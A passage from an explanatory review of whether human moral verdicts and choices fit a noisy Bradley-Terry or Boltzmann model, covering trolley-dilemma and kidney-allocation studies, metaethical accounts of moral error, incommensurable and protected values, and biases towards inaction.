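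Friedrich (2025), in *The geometry of moral decision making*, interprets nearly the same mathematics differently. He treats the penalty for leaving the default as the influence of deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences, and V as expected utility. β then sets how far a person may depart from the rules for the sake of good consequences. (When he applies the framework to restrictions of constitutional rights, he leaves β for a legislature or court to decide.) A low β could therefore describe a utilitarian who makes little effort to think or a conscientious person who keeps to the rules, and only the utilitarian makes mistakes by their own standards.

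### Choices that depart from verdicts

Some sources of error in choices needn't affect verdicts. A person who finds a wallet may correctly judge that they ought to return it, then keep the money through a failure of self-control. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or akrasia.

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall and colleagues gave people money they could give up to spare someone else electric shocks. People kept more when the money and shocks were real than when both were imaginary. Temptation seems to explain the difference, but both conditions measured choices rather than moral verdicts, so the comparison doesn't establish that anyone acted against a verdict.

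Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013), in *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, asked 240 students for both verdicts and hypothetical choices on 15 moral dilemmas about sacrificing one or a few people to save more. After each dilemma, the students answered "Is it acceptable to…?" (the verdict) and "Would you…?" (the choice). They approved the sacrifice 43% of the time and said they would carry it out 51% of the time. On nine non-moral problems, such as whether to repair a television or buy a new one for the same price, they gave the appropriate answer to each question 89% of the time. General carelessness about one of the questions therefore can't explain the difference on the moral dilemmas.

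Tassy and colleagues also varied the victim's relationship to the student, which affected choices more than verdicts:

| Potential victim | Called the sacrifice acceptable (verdict) | Said they would do it (choice) |
|---|---|---|
| Parent, sibling or child | 38% | 30% |
| Cousin, uncle or similar | 42% | 40% |
| Friend | 43% | 49% |
| Stranger | 50% | 58% |

(The captions of two tables in the paper appear to have changed places. These figures follow the version letters in its methods section.)

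Each step away from the student's family multiplied the odds of approving the sacrifice by 1.17 and the odds of choosing it by 1.49. On the logarithmic scale of the Bradley-Terry model, closeness affected choices about two and a half times as much as verdicts. A difference in β can't explain this, because a higher β would magnify every influence on choice equally, and each step up in the number of lives saved multiplied the odds by 1.19 for both verdicts and choices. (Tassy and colleagues report this result but state in their abstract that the number had no effect.) A learner that treated the choices as verdicts would therefore overestimate how much moral weight the students gave to family.

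The two answers don't always conflict. A person can think it acceptable to sacrifice their brother and still refuse to do it, since acceptable acts needn't be obligatory. The answers about strangers are harder to reconcile, because some students must have said they would do something they had just called unacceptable. Tassy and colleagues suggest akrasia and partly separate psychological processes as explanations. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford offer the simpler explanation that people deciding what to do consider more than whether an act is permissible.

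Other studies that asked both questions support the same conclusion. According to *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would make the sacrifice, but not significantly more likely to call it acceptable. In *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, making the proposed action more plausible increased the number of people who chose it but had no significant effect on verdicts. Both findings are weaker evidence than they may appear, because an effect can be similar in size for both questions but statistically significant for only one.

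Hypothetical choices can also differ from real ones. Bostyn et al. (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, told 192 students that a painful shock was about to hit a cage of five mice, and that pressing a button would send it to a cage with one mouse instead. No shock ever came. Another 83 students read about the same situation and answered "Would you press the button?" In the laboratory, 16% of students did not press the button, compared with 34% of those who imagined the situation.

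All the students had earlier rated how morally appropriate it was to sacrifice one person for several in ten other dilemmas. These verdicts predicted the imagined choice, with each one-point increase on the five-point scale multiplying the odds of saying "yes" by 2.14. For the real choice, the figure was 1.35 and not statistically significant. Bostyn et al. conclude that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for behaviour. This seems too strong, because the statistics they report imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7 for the real choice, which includes 2.14. They did find that students who had been more favourable to sacrifice felt less doubt and discomfort about their decision in the laboratory.

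Colman and colleagues note that Bostyn et al. never asked whether pressing the button was right, so the comparison between 16% and 34% is between two kinds of choice. Their own experiments used meals for children in a Ugandan orphanage and found a difference in the opposite direction: 91% of British and 73% of Chinese participants said they would take a meal from one child to save the meals of five others, but only 80% and 49% did so when the decision was real. In a related experiment, people judged it permissible to flick a switch more often than to drag a photograph of the single child into the path of the threat. They didn't act significantly differently in the two cases, although their verdicts were still related to their behaviour.

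In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, Bostyn and colleagues report a later, larger experiment with real shocks to people. Each of 794 participants could let two people receive a shock or redirect it to a third. Answers to hypothetical dilemmas predicted these choices moderately well, though Bostyn writes in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality* that they did so only very modestly. About a third of participants reversed their decision when they faced the dilemma again, mostly to share out the pain. By then somebody had already received a shock, and the participants thought this mattered. A learner that treated the two decisions as repeated observations of one value gap would count the reversals as noise.

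### What a verdict could be an error about

Suppose eight out of ten people say that act A is morally better than act B. The model can attribute the two dissenting verdicts to error only if there is something for the dissenters to be wrong about.

Moral realists hold that some acts are better than others regardless of what anyone thinks. On their view, V is a fact, and a verdict that doesn't match it is an error. The eight may then be the ones who are mistaken, as most people in many societies were when they accepted slavery. Asking more people averages out independent errors, but not an error that everybody shares.

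Verdicts alone also can't establish that people track the moral facts at all. In the Bradley-Terry model, reversing the sign of β and of every value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so people who reliably prefer the worse act look the same as people who reliably prefer the better one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a more general result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), that a preference for simpler explanations doesn't remove this ambiguity. Realists need an independent reason to think that β is positive. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that they lack one, because natural selection favoured attitudes that helped our ancestors reproduce, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if these matched independent moral facts. Some realists, including David Enoch, reply that survival is at least somewhat good, so selection would have pushed us towards some true beliefs. This reply seems to support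 verdicts on murder better than verdicts on the treatment of animals.

Ideal-observer theorists identify moral value with what a fully informed and impartial observer would approve of. Constructivists tie it to what people would accept from a suitable standpoint, such as an agreement under fair conditions. On either view, a verdict is an error if the right kind of reflection would overturn it. This fits the account of noise as limited reasoning. Kanwal and colleagues similarly measure error against an agent with unlimited capacity, without arguing for any particular moral values. Researchers can partly test for such errors by giving people more facts and time and seeing which verdicts change.

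Reflection may lead different people to different conclusions. If the standard is each judge's own view after reflection, the eight judges and the two who disagree with them could all be right. Fitting a single V to all ten would then treat a real difference in values as a mistake.

Expressivists hold that "that was wrong" expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, and doesn't describe a moral fact. On the simplest version of this view, there is no moral fact to get wrong, though people can still click the wrong button, misunderstand what happened or hold attitudes that clash. An expressivist can keep the formula by treating V as the strength of a person's approval, but ten people's verdicts would then be evidence about ten sets of attitudes, not about one quantity they were all trying to estimate.

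Many expressivists want more room for error than this. For Simon Blackburn, admitting that one might be mistaken is roughly admitting that one's attitude might change if one's outlook improved, which comes close to the ideal observer's standard. Andy Egan objected in 2007 that people could then never think they were mistaken in an attitude that would survive every improvement, though they could think this of other people. On J. L. Mackie's error theory, all claims about moral value are false, so the eight and the two are equally mistaken and no noise model can separate them.

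### Intuitions as noisy data

Some philosophers defend a method similar in spirit to the Boltzmann model. In his 2013 doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Nick Beckstead compares moral theorizing to fitting a curve through scattered points. A wiggly enough curve passes through every point, but if the measurements contain errors, it fits the errors too and predicts new points badly. Similarly, a moral theory with enough exceptions can match every intuition about particular cases. If intuitions are often wrong, we should expect the true theory to contradict some of them and give more weight to simplicity.

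The assumed error rate can change which moral principle comes out ahead. Suppose a simple principle agrees with 18 of someone's 20 verdicts, a complicated one adds two exceptions and agrees with all 20, and we start out thinking the simple one 20 times as likely. If β times the value gap is 2 in every case, people err 12% of the time, and the two verdicts that don't fit the simple principle favour the complicated one by about 55 to 1. Combined with the starting odds, this puts the complicated principle ahead by 2.7 to 1. If β times the gap is only 1, people err 27% of the time, the same two verdicts favour the complicated principle by only 7.4 to 1, and the simple one stays ahead by 2.7 to 1.

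Beckstead's reasons for expecting many errors include the moral practices that past societies accepted, psychological research on bias, and proofs that some widely shared intuitions contradict each other. The proofs are particularly strong evidence because they show that some intuition is false without anyone having to know which one.

In *Revisionary Intuitionism* (2008), Michael Huemer accepts that intuitions are evidence but thinks some are more reliable than others. He argues that emotion, culture and evolution distort our reactions to concrete cases more than they distort abstract, formal intuitions, such as that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. In the model, each class of intuition would have its own β, and the formal ones would have the highest.

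There are reasonable objections to both. Scientists trust simple curves partly because simple laws have a good record of predicting new measurements, and moral theories have no comparable record. W. D. Ross and other pluralists think morality contains several basic duties with no formula for weighing them, and if they are right, the exceptions might be correct. Abstract principles can also seem obvious only because nobody has thought of the case that refutes them. And the calculation above assumes independent errors, which Beckstead's historical examples give us reason to doubt.

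### Values that don't fit on one scale

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons, rather than having a utility function and applying it noisily. People often do this using concepts such as honesty or health, which both describe and evaluate. In their account, a person evaluates the options under each concept, weighs these evaluations against each other where possible, and then decides. A single V records at most the result of the weighing.

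Sometimes a person can't weigh their options against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option, yet not consider them equally good. The same can happen with a moral verdict, such as whether betraying a friend is worse than humiliating a stranger.

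The Bradley-Terry model can't represent two acts as hard to compare. If people split evenly between A and B, it assigns the acts equal value. It then predicts that, at β = 1, improving A by 1 unit will lead 73% of people to favour it. But if A and B are hard to compare, a slight improvement to A may leave people as torn as before. A researcher could test for this by asking people to compare B with both the original and the improved A, preferably with a "neither" button. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing such cases with several values for each option or with a range, so that one option counts as better only when its range lies wholly above the other's.

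They cite experiments that found incomplete preferences of this kind, though the experiments were about choices, not moral verdicts. They also accept that a utility function can be a useful approximation, partly because it is compact. A single scale with noise may work well enough for verdicts that depend on one consideration, such as which of two thefts was worse. It is least plausible for comparisons between different kinds of wrong, where an even split in verdicts may mean that people see both acts clearly but have no common measure for them.

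## Do moral errors shrink as the value gap grows?

Under the Bradley-Terry model, people err about half the time when two options are almost equally good and almost never when one is far better. Testing this requires a measure of the gap in value between the options. Researchers can't observe moral value, so they usually estimate the gap from the same verdicts whose errors they want to study. If errors then look rarer at larger gaps, that is partly because of how the gaps were estimated.

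### Estimating the gap from the verdicts

Suppose ten people judge 100 pairs of acts, each tossing a coin for every pair. By chance, about 11 pairs will split 8 to 2 or more unevenly. If a researcher fits a separate gap to each pair, these pairs will seem to have large gaps and few errors, while the evenly split pairs will seem to have small gaps and many errors. The data will appear to support the model even though the verdicts were random.

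Collecting new answers would reveal the mistake, because the same 11 pairs would split about evenly. It wouldn't help with pairs that most people get wrong, because the model would still count the few correct answers as errors.

Verdicts can still contradict the model. Three acts form three pairs but have only two independent value gaps, so the model predicts the verdicts on the third pair from those on the other two. Models that build values from features are easier to prove wrong, because a few weights must account for thousands of verdicts. But the best evidence comes from studies that estimate the gap from data other than the verdicts they are trying to explain.

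Researchers can calculate the gap from the story that people read. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* does this for verdicts on whether an act is acceptable. It compares the utility of a world where nobody does the act with that of a world where everyone who wants to do it does so, and enters the difference into a logistic function with a bias term. The verdicts determine the steepness of the curve but not the gap. But the researcher must assume that people judge acts by making this comparison.

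### Psychological Value Theory

Another option is to measure values in a separate task, as Cohen, Cromley and Freda did in six experiments in *Psychological value theory* (2021). They define a thing's psychological value as its importance, worth or usefulness to the person considering it.

The researchers measure personal value with magnitude estimation, a method from research on the senses. American undergraduates were told that a chimpanzee was worth 1,000 points and scored other things in proportion, so something twice as valuable got 2,000. The items included people such as a nun or a thief, groups of people, and objects such as a toaster. The students were also told that personal value isn't the same as price. For example, a first school report may be worth little money but matter a lot to its owner.

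Students' estimates for each item differ, and Cohen and colleagues assume that one person's impression of the item varies from moment to moment in the same way. For each pair of items, they calculate how much the two distributions of estimates overlap, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical distributions). A large overlap means the value gap is small compared with the noise.

They use a random walk to turn overlap into a prediction. At each step, a person draws one impression of each option's value and moves towards whichever looks better, responding once they have moved far enough in one direction. In the simplest such walk, each step favours A with probability p, and the person picks the first option to get b steps ahead:

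P(A) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^b)

This is the Bradley-Terry model, with b in place of β and the logarithm of p/(1 − p) in place of the value gap. The table uses b = 5.

| Chance that a step favours A | Chance of picking A | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 55% | 73% | 23 |
| 60% | 88% | 19 |
| 75% | 99.6% | 10 |

Close options therefore lead to more errors and slower responses. On this account, β measures how much evidence a person wants before answering. The walk that Cohen and colleagues fit is more complex (for example, the weight of the evidence can change over time), so it follows this curve only roughly.

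*Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations* tests the theory by using values from American students to predict the responses of British and Chinese students. Participants read that one person was about to die and that saving them would cause someone else's death. Each person had one of 23 social roles, such as terrorist, judge or orphan. Two of the three experiments also included groups of 3 to 9 or 47 to 53 people in these roles. The question was "Would you save…?", so the responses were choices rather than moral verdicts, despite the paper's title.

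| Participants | Options | Number analysed | Variation in the averages that the model explained (r²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| British students | Individuals | 32 | 0.88 |
| British students | Individuals and groups | 58 | 0.91 |
| Chinese students | Individuals and groups | 39 | 0.93 |

(The fit for the Chinese students depended on a bias towards doing nothing. Without it, r² was 0.32.)

Participants saved the more valued option less often, and took longer to respond, as the overlap grew. This pattern wasn't guaranteed, because the values came from different people doing a different task in another country. Cohen and Quinlan (2025), in *Why moral judgments change across variations of trolley-like problems*, emphasize this advantage over models that estimate the values from the responses and can therefore fit many more patterns. They analysed data from 74 of 82 American students, who faced an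 average of 186 dilemmas each, and again found that students chose the more valued person less often as the overlap grew.

The r² values describe averages over many trials at each level of overlap, and the models had four or five adjustable parameters, so a good fit doesn't mean the theory can predict what a particular person will do. The values assigned to people are personal valuations, not judgments about how good or bad an act is. Someone who thinks every life matters equally, but who personally values an astronaut above a thief, makes no moral mistake by saving the thief.

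The researchers removed participants who saved the more valued option in no more than half the dilemmas, reasoning that they weren't paying attention. This excluded one person from the first British experiment and five from the second. But someone who refused on principle to kill anyone would answer "no" every time. They would save the more valued option in about half the dilemmas, so they could be excluded even though their answers were deliberate.

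Even with these reservations, the results are good evidence that when people choose between others they value differently, they make fewer errors as the gap in value grows. The results are weaker evidence for the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the error rate depends only on the difference in value. In Psychological Value Theory, two pairs with the same average difference can have different error rates, because people's impressions of some items vary more than their impressions of others.

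### Response times in the Moral Machine

Response times offer another check, since a modeller can fit values to people's answers without using them. Kim and colleagues fitted values this way to 22,451 verdicts from 1,727 American visitors to the Moral Machine. They excluded responses that took more than two minutes, because visitors could leave and come back. They measured the model's certainty about each verdict as the distance between its predicted probability of swerving and 50%.

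Visitors answered more slowly when the model was less certain. That certainty came from the same verdicts, but the fitting did not require it to be related to speed. This suggests that the fitted value gaps reflect how hard people find a dilemma. *Use of a Rasch model to predict response times* (2012) applies a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model to response times in trolley dilemmas.

Still, Kim and colleagues show the relationship only in a graph and don't estimate its strength. Some dilemmas may also have taken longer because they had more characters to read about, and the model's predictions for crowded scenes may have been less certain for unrelated reasons. Slow answers also aren't necessarily wrong. Asking people the same question again helps to measure errors directly.

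### The same kidney patients, several times

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people for a comparative moral verdict on which of two hypothetical patients "should receive priority" for a kidney. Each patient had eight features, such as their number of dependent children, the years of life they would gain, their drinking habits and their past violent crimes.

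Participants could do up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, about 45 hours apart on average. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers changed the order of the features and the position of the patients each time to make people less likely to remember their answers. They analysed data from the 404 people who gave valid responses in at least three sessions.

The six repeated comparisons varied in difficulty. In the two easiest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. Two more had two features favouring each patient and no difference in the other four. The last two had four features favouring each patient.

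On average, people departed from their own more common answer 6% to 20% of the time, and did so significantly more often in the harder comparisons. These rates are closer to chance than they look. Someone who answered the same comparison six times by tossing a coin would depart from their more common answer only about 34% of the time, because one answer usually comes up more often by chance.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's answers to the unrepeated comparisons, then used the weights to estimate the value gap in the repeated ones. This partly avoids the circularity, because the gap and the inconsistency come from different answers. In a regression with 2,414 observations, the share of consistent answers was 4.3 percentage points higher for each additional unit of gap.

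The regression supports the direction of the effect but not its shape, because it fits a straight line. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of picking the better option rises by 23 percentage points between a gap of 0 and a gap of 1, but by only about 1 point between 4 and 5. Some of the association may also come from differences between people, since a careless participant's answers produce both inconsistent verdicts and small weights, which lead to small gaps. The regression partly corrects for this by giving each participant their own baseline. The simpler finding that people were less consistent when more features conflicted doesn't have this problem, because everyone judged the same six comparisons.

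Two other results are harder to explain with a single β. At a given gap, people were less consistent if their fitted models spread weight over more features and, to a lesser extent, if they took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency isn't just random noise, since it depends on how people think. But the Boltzmann model predicts noise that depends on difficulty. The effect of using more features is better evidence against the single-β model, though careless answers could also make a person's weights look more spread out than they are.

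The researchers divided participants into four groups, according to how often they changed their answers and how much the models fitted to their separate sessions disagreed:

| Answers to repeated comparisons | Models from different sessions | Participants | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on fewer features |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Relied on fewer features |
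| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many features, with changing weights |

The changing weights in the last group may partly be noise. Each session's model is based on only 60 answers, so inconsistent answers alone would make the weights change. The measure of how far the weights have moved is also a running total, so it can't fall from one session to the next.

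There is also some sign of real change in how participants answered. In the last group, a Bradley-Terry neural network trained on one session made less accurate predictions as participants answered more questions after that session. This was true for three of the four training sessions. Constant noise would make predictions inaccurate, but not increasingly so. People may have tired or changed their minds after thinking about the cases, and their verdicts don't show which.

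The answers that the researchers discarded also provide evidence about very large value gaps. Each session included two attention checks in which one patient would gain no years of life and was certain to reject the kidney. The formula predicts that almost nobody would favour that patient, yet the researchers excluded 183 of the 1,410 participants for failing these checks. Excluding them was reasonable for a study of moral preferences, but it removed many of the lapses that a reward learner would have to deal with.

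### Noisy but consistent rankings

Researchers can also test whether people's answers fit a consistent ranking without measuring value gaps. If someone thinks A is better than B and B is better than C, they should think A is better than C. This property is called transitivity. A person who makes mistakes will sometimes violate it, so a fair test must allow for noise.

Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on another group's paper, *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, describe two ways to do this. Under weak stochastic transitivity, a person has one ranking and picks the better option in each pair at least half the time. Under a random preference model, the ranking itself varies from one answer to the next but is always transitive. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* gives the condition that the random preference model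 imposes on any three options:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Suppose a person picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. The models then differ greatly in what they require of the remaining pair:

| Assumption | How often the person must pick A over C |
|---|---|
| Random preference | At least 46% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% |
| Errors never become more common as the gap grows | At least 73% |
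| Bradley-Terry model | 88% |

*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* tested both kinds of noisy transitivity on 28 people. Its abstract refers to both "choices" and "moral preferences", so it is unclear whether participants gave verdicts. Everyone's data were consistent with both a single ranking plus noise and a ranking that varied. A third model, with a single ranking but very little noise, performed poorly. A Bayesian comparison favoured the varying rankings.

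This gives some support to treating moral responses as noisy observations of an underlying order. But the two successful models are much more permissive than Bradley-Terry. A person could satisfy weak stochastic transitivity while erring 40% of the time on every pair, however far apart the options were. The low-noise model's failure shows that errors were fairly common, but it doesn't show that they were concentrated where the value gaps were small. Testing the assumption in the third row of the table would address that question more directly, but none of the three models imposes it.

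In *Intransitivity Is Invisible*, Robin Hanson argues that we should attribute apparent cycles in moral intuitions to error, even if the moral truth contains real cycles, because our moral judgment isn't clear enough to distinguish real cycles from mistakes. This seems sensible for an isolated cycle, but it would be less plausible to call a cycle noise if it kept appearing when people had time to think.

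### Numbers of lives, and the unit of the gap

So far the evidence mostly supports the assumption, but it concerns gaps in perceived value. The results are different when the gap is a number of lives. According to Cohen and colleagues, the value people see in a group depends heavily on who is in it and very little on its size.

The experiments with British and Chinese students found the same pattern. The difference in group size explained 34% of the variation in how often British students saved the larger group, and 31% for Chinese students. A model based on psychological value explained 87% for both. Group size didn't predict response times. Saving the smaller group isn't necessarily a mistake, since many people would rather save one nun than 47 terrorists. But if every life counts equally, the participants made large errors even when one group was much larger than the other.

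Related evidence comes from judgments of how beneficial a policy is, which are neither moral verdicts nor choices. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues found that people considered saving a fixed number of lives more beneficial when fewer lives were at risk overall. They compare this to perception, where a given change is harder to notice when the stimulus is already strong.

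Suppose, for illustration, that perceived value is the logarithm of the number of lives, and that β is 1. The probability of saving the larger group is then its share of everyone at risk:

| Lives in each group | Gap in lives | Gap in perceived value | Probability of saving the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 or 1 | 10 | 2.40 | 92% |
| 20 or 10 | 10 | 0.69 | 67% |
| 1,010 or 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 50.2% |
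| 2,000 or 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.69 | 67% |

Errors shrink consistently as the gap in perceived value grows, but not as the gap in lives grows. The same gap of ten lives can produce error rates from 8% to almost 50%, and people can err more often at a gap of 1,000 lives than when choosing between 11 people and one. An excellent fit on the logarithmic scale therefore doesn't show that people rarely make mistakes when many lives are at stake.

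Replacing every magnitude estimate with its logarithm preserves the order of the estimates and the area where two distributions overlap, but it changes the difference between the distributions' averages. The Bradley-Terry model depends on that difference, so good predictions from overlap don't establish that the original point scale would predict equally well in the Bradley-Terry formula.

*Moral preference reversals* (2024) reports that moral judgments can completely reverse from one task to another, so that a different option comes out ahead. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* found such reversals in judgments of how ethical treatments were. Quantities seemed to matter more when people adjusted a number to make two treatments equal, and qualitative differences seemed to matter more when they chose or gave ratings. A value gap measured with one task may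 therefore have the wrong sign for predicting verdicts in another.

### Values that people won't trade

Some people say that certain acts are wrong whatever the benefits. In 1997, Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca called the values behind such judgments protected values. For example, someone might hold that killing an innocent person is equally wrong whether it saves five people or five million.

Suppose the value of saving lives grows in proportion to their number. The Bradley-Terry model can then fit a refusal to kill to save five million people only by treating the killing as worse than the loss of five million lives. It still implies that the person will approve of the killing once the number is large enough, and that their verdicts will be nearly random around the point where they switch. A person with a truly protected value never switches, so no finite penalty for killing can represent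 that value when the benefit can grow without limit.

Whether such verdicts are errors depends on the moral theory. A utilitarian would count them as errors that don't become less common as the gap grows. Someone who accepts the rule would count them as correct verdicts about acts far below the threshold of permissibility, and would not find their consistency surprising. More verdicts won't settle this dispute, because it is about what V should measure.

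Many values may not be fully protected from trade-offs. Baron and Sarah Leshner found in 2000 that people often gave up their claims to absolute values after thinking about counterexamples. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* asked people for verdicts on how many civilians should be sacrificed in 21 versions of a wartime dilemma. Participants could compromise by naming intermediate numbers, and the study reports that their judgments balanced conflicting values. Questionnaires with only two answers may therefore make people look more absolutist than they are. A learner would do better with cases that cover a wide range of stakes, since a refusal at one level doesn't show whether a person would refuse at every level.

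### Options with no common measure

Walasek and Brown (2023) argue that psychologists and economists have wrongly assumed that a single utility scale solves the problem of comparing different kinds of value. Placing two options on one scale doesn't explain how a person could weigh them against each other.

People who have no common measure for comparing two options may stay evenly split after one option improves slightly, whereas the Bradley-Terry model predicts a shift. Suppose people split evenly between two kidney patients, one with four children and one who has waited much longer for a transplant. The patient with children then gains one extra year of life. If β times the value of that year is 0.5, the model predicts that 62% of people will favour this patient. About 130 independent answers would usually be enough to distinguish this from an even split.

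A flat result could also mean that people don't care much about one year. To rule this out, a researcher could ask people to compare the patient who gains the extra year with an otherwise identical patient who doesn't. The Bradley-Terry model again predicts 62%, because the gap is the same. But surely almost everyone would favour the patient who gains more, since the other patient has no advantage. In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky discussed the same problem for choices, using the example of a trip to Paris with and without an extra dollar.

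This objection holds even if people can eventually weigh children against waiting time, because they will still find it easier to compare two patients who differ in only one respect. The size of the value gap alone therefore can't predict how often they err, and a β estimated from these easier comparisons will be too high for cases that involve different kinds of moral consideration.

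## Are moral errors symmetric?

The Boltzmann likelihood is symmetric in two ways. First, positions and labels don't matter. The formula represents each option only by its value, so printing an option on the left or calling it "option 1" leaves the probabilities unchanged. Second, mistakes are equally likely in both directions for a given value gap. If β times the gap is 2, the model predicts that people wrongly pick B 12% of the time when A is better, and wrongly pick A 12% of the time when B is better.

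Researchers can deal with a preference for one position by shuffling the options. Suppose β is 1, the better option is worth 2 units more than the other, and a person leans towards the left-hand button as if it were worth 1 extra unit. They answer correctly 95% of the time when the better option is on the left and 73% of the time when it is on the right. With random positions, they get 84% right whichever option is better. The errors are symmetric again, but the person looks slightly less reliable than they would without the lean, when they would get 88% right.

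Shuffling the order of the options can't remove a bias towards inaction, because doing nothing is the same choice wherever it appears in the list. A person could ignore the order completely and still err more often towards inaction than towards action.

### Adding a bias term

To allow for such a lean, a modeller adds a constant b to the value gap:

P(do nothing) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(V(do nothing) − V(act) + b)))

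With b at zero this is the Bradley-Terry model. The table shows how often people err when β and b are both 1.

| Value gap | Errors without bias | Errors when acting is better | Errors when doing nothing is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 62% | 18% |
| 1 | 27% | 50% | 12% |
| 2 | 12% | 27% | 5% |
| 4 | 2% | 5% | 0.7% |

Moral errors can become rarer in both directions as the gap in value between acting and not acting grows, and still be asymmetric. If people are biased against acting by an amount b, most of them judge the case wrongly when acting is better by less than b.

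Whether β multiplies the bias also matters. In the formula above it does, so b is a fixed amount of value and offsets the same gap however careful the person is. In Ortega and Braun's account, where β reflects how much effort thinking takes, the person's default response is added after β multiplies the gap. A default of 1 then cancels a gap of 1 at β = 1, but only a gap of 0.25 at β = 4. The two versions give different probabilities only if β changes.

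### A head start for doing nothing

The random-walk model in Psychological Value Theory can represent bias through its starting point. Without bias, the walk starts halfway between the two response boundaries. *Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations* also fits a version that starts closer to "do nothing" to the same "Would you save…?" choices as before. It measures the shift as a percentage of the distance from the middle to that boundary.

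| Participants | Shift towards doing nothing | r² without bias | r² with bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| British students, individuals | 10% | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| British students, individuals and groups | 4% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Chinese students, individuals and groups | 57% | 0.32 | 0.93 |

In the second British experiment the shift improved the fit so little that the researchers kept the simpler model.

A simple walk illustrates the size of the Chinese shift. Suppose each boundary is five steps from the middle and the person starts three steps towards "do nothing", a shift of 60%.

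| Chance that a step favours the better option | Correct without bias | Correct when acting is better | Correct when doing nothing is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (equal values) | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| 55% | 73% | 38% | 92% |
| 60% | 88% | 57% | 98% |
| 75% | 99.6% | 89% | 99.99% |

In the first row neither option is better, so "correct" just means picking the option named. The researchers fitted a more complicated walk, so these percentages are only illustrative.

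The researchers conclude that the two cultures share values but differ in bias. The comparison includes only 39 Chinese students, and culture wasn't the only difference between the groups. The British students worked in a laboratory cubicle after practice trials, while the Chinese students used their own computers and had no practice. Still, earlier studies also found Chinese participants less willing to act in such dilemmas, and Colman and colleagues' experiments with orphanage meals suggest the same. A real difference between the populations seems likely, though 57% is an unreliable estimate of its size.

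### Making one mistake costlier

According to the same researchers, the starting point reflects how bad two mistakes seem: failing to act when the more valued person is about to die, and acting to save the less valued person. Someone who dreads the second mistake more will want stronger evidence before acting.

Cohen and Quinlan tested this idea in three experiments with American students, again asking "Would you save…?". In the first, the students acted in only 38% of dilemmas, although acting would have saved the more valued person about half the time. In the second, the person due to die would be tortured to death over several days, which was meant to make inaction worse. The students acted 44% of the time. The third kept the torture but replaced one of the earlier methods of killing the bystander, strangling, with a humane lethal injection. Action rose to 48%, which was not significantly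 different from half.

Cohen and Quinlan also compared two ways of building the bias into the walk, which they describe as a race between the condemned person and the bystander. The bystander could get a head start, which is a shift in the starting point, or faster shoes, which correspond to a constant that favours the bystander at every comparison of values, much like the bias term b. Both make inaction more common, but they predict slightly different response times. In the first experiment, the model with faster shoes fit the data clearly better. Under that model, the overall bias towards inaction was 0.46 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.16 and 0.13 in the next two. The study of British and Chinese students tested only a head start, so its figures might differ under the other model.

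The random walk can't distinguish the faster shoes from a higher value for the bystander. Cohen and Quinlan acknowledge this but prefer to call the shoes a bias, because research on perception shows that changing the payoffs for right and wrong answers moves people's criterion for responding, not what they perceive.

This argument isn't convincing here. Paying people more to detect a faint tone doesn't change the tone, but telling them that a nun will be tortured as well as killed changes what is at stake in saving her. Most people would value saving her from torture and death more than saving her from death alone, so the value gap has plausibly grown. The students' values for "a nun" came from a task with no mention of torture, so they couldn't reflect this difference.

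Verdicts could still be asymmetric if condemning a permissible act and excusing a wrong one are not equally bad. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this means convicting only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. Someone who applied the same standard to moral verdicts would excuse many wrong acts and condemn few permissible ones, even while using the evidence sensibly each time.

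Such a judge's two verdicts differ in strength as evidence. In the threshold model with β at 1 and a bias of 2 towards "permissible", the judge calls a bad act 2 units below the threshold wrong 50% of the time, and an acceptable act 2 units above it wrong 1.8% of the time. If an act must be one of these two, a verdict of "wrong" favours the bad act by about 28 to 1, while "permissible" favours the acceptable one by only about 2 to 1. Without the bias, each verdict would favour the corresponding act by about 7 to 1.

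It is less clear whether being too harsh or too lenient is the worse error on an anonymous questionnaire about invented people. No one will go to prison because of an answer, and some participants may worry more about seeming to approve of a killing than about being unfair to the killer.

### The CNI model

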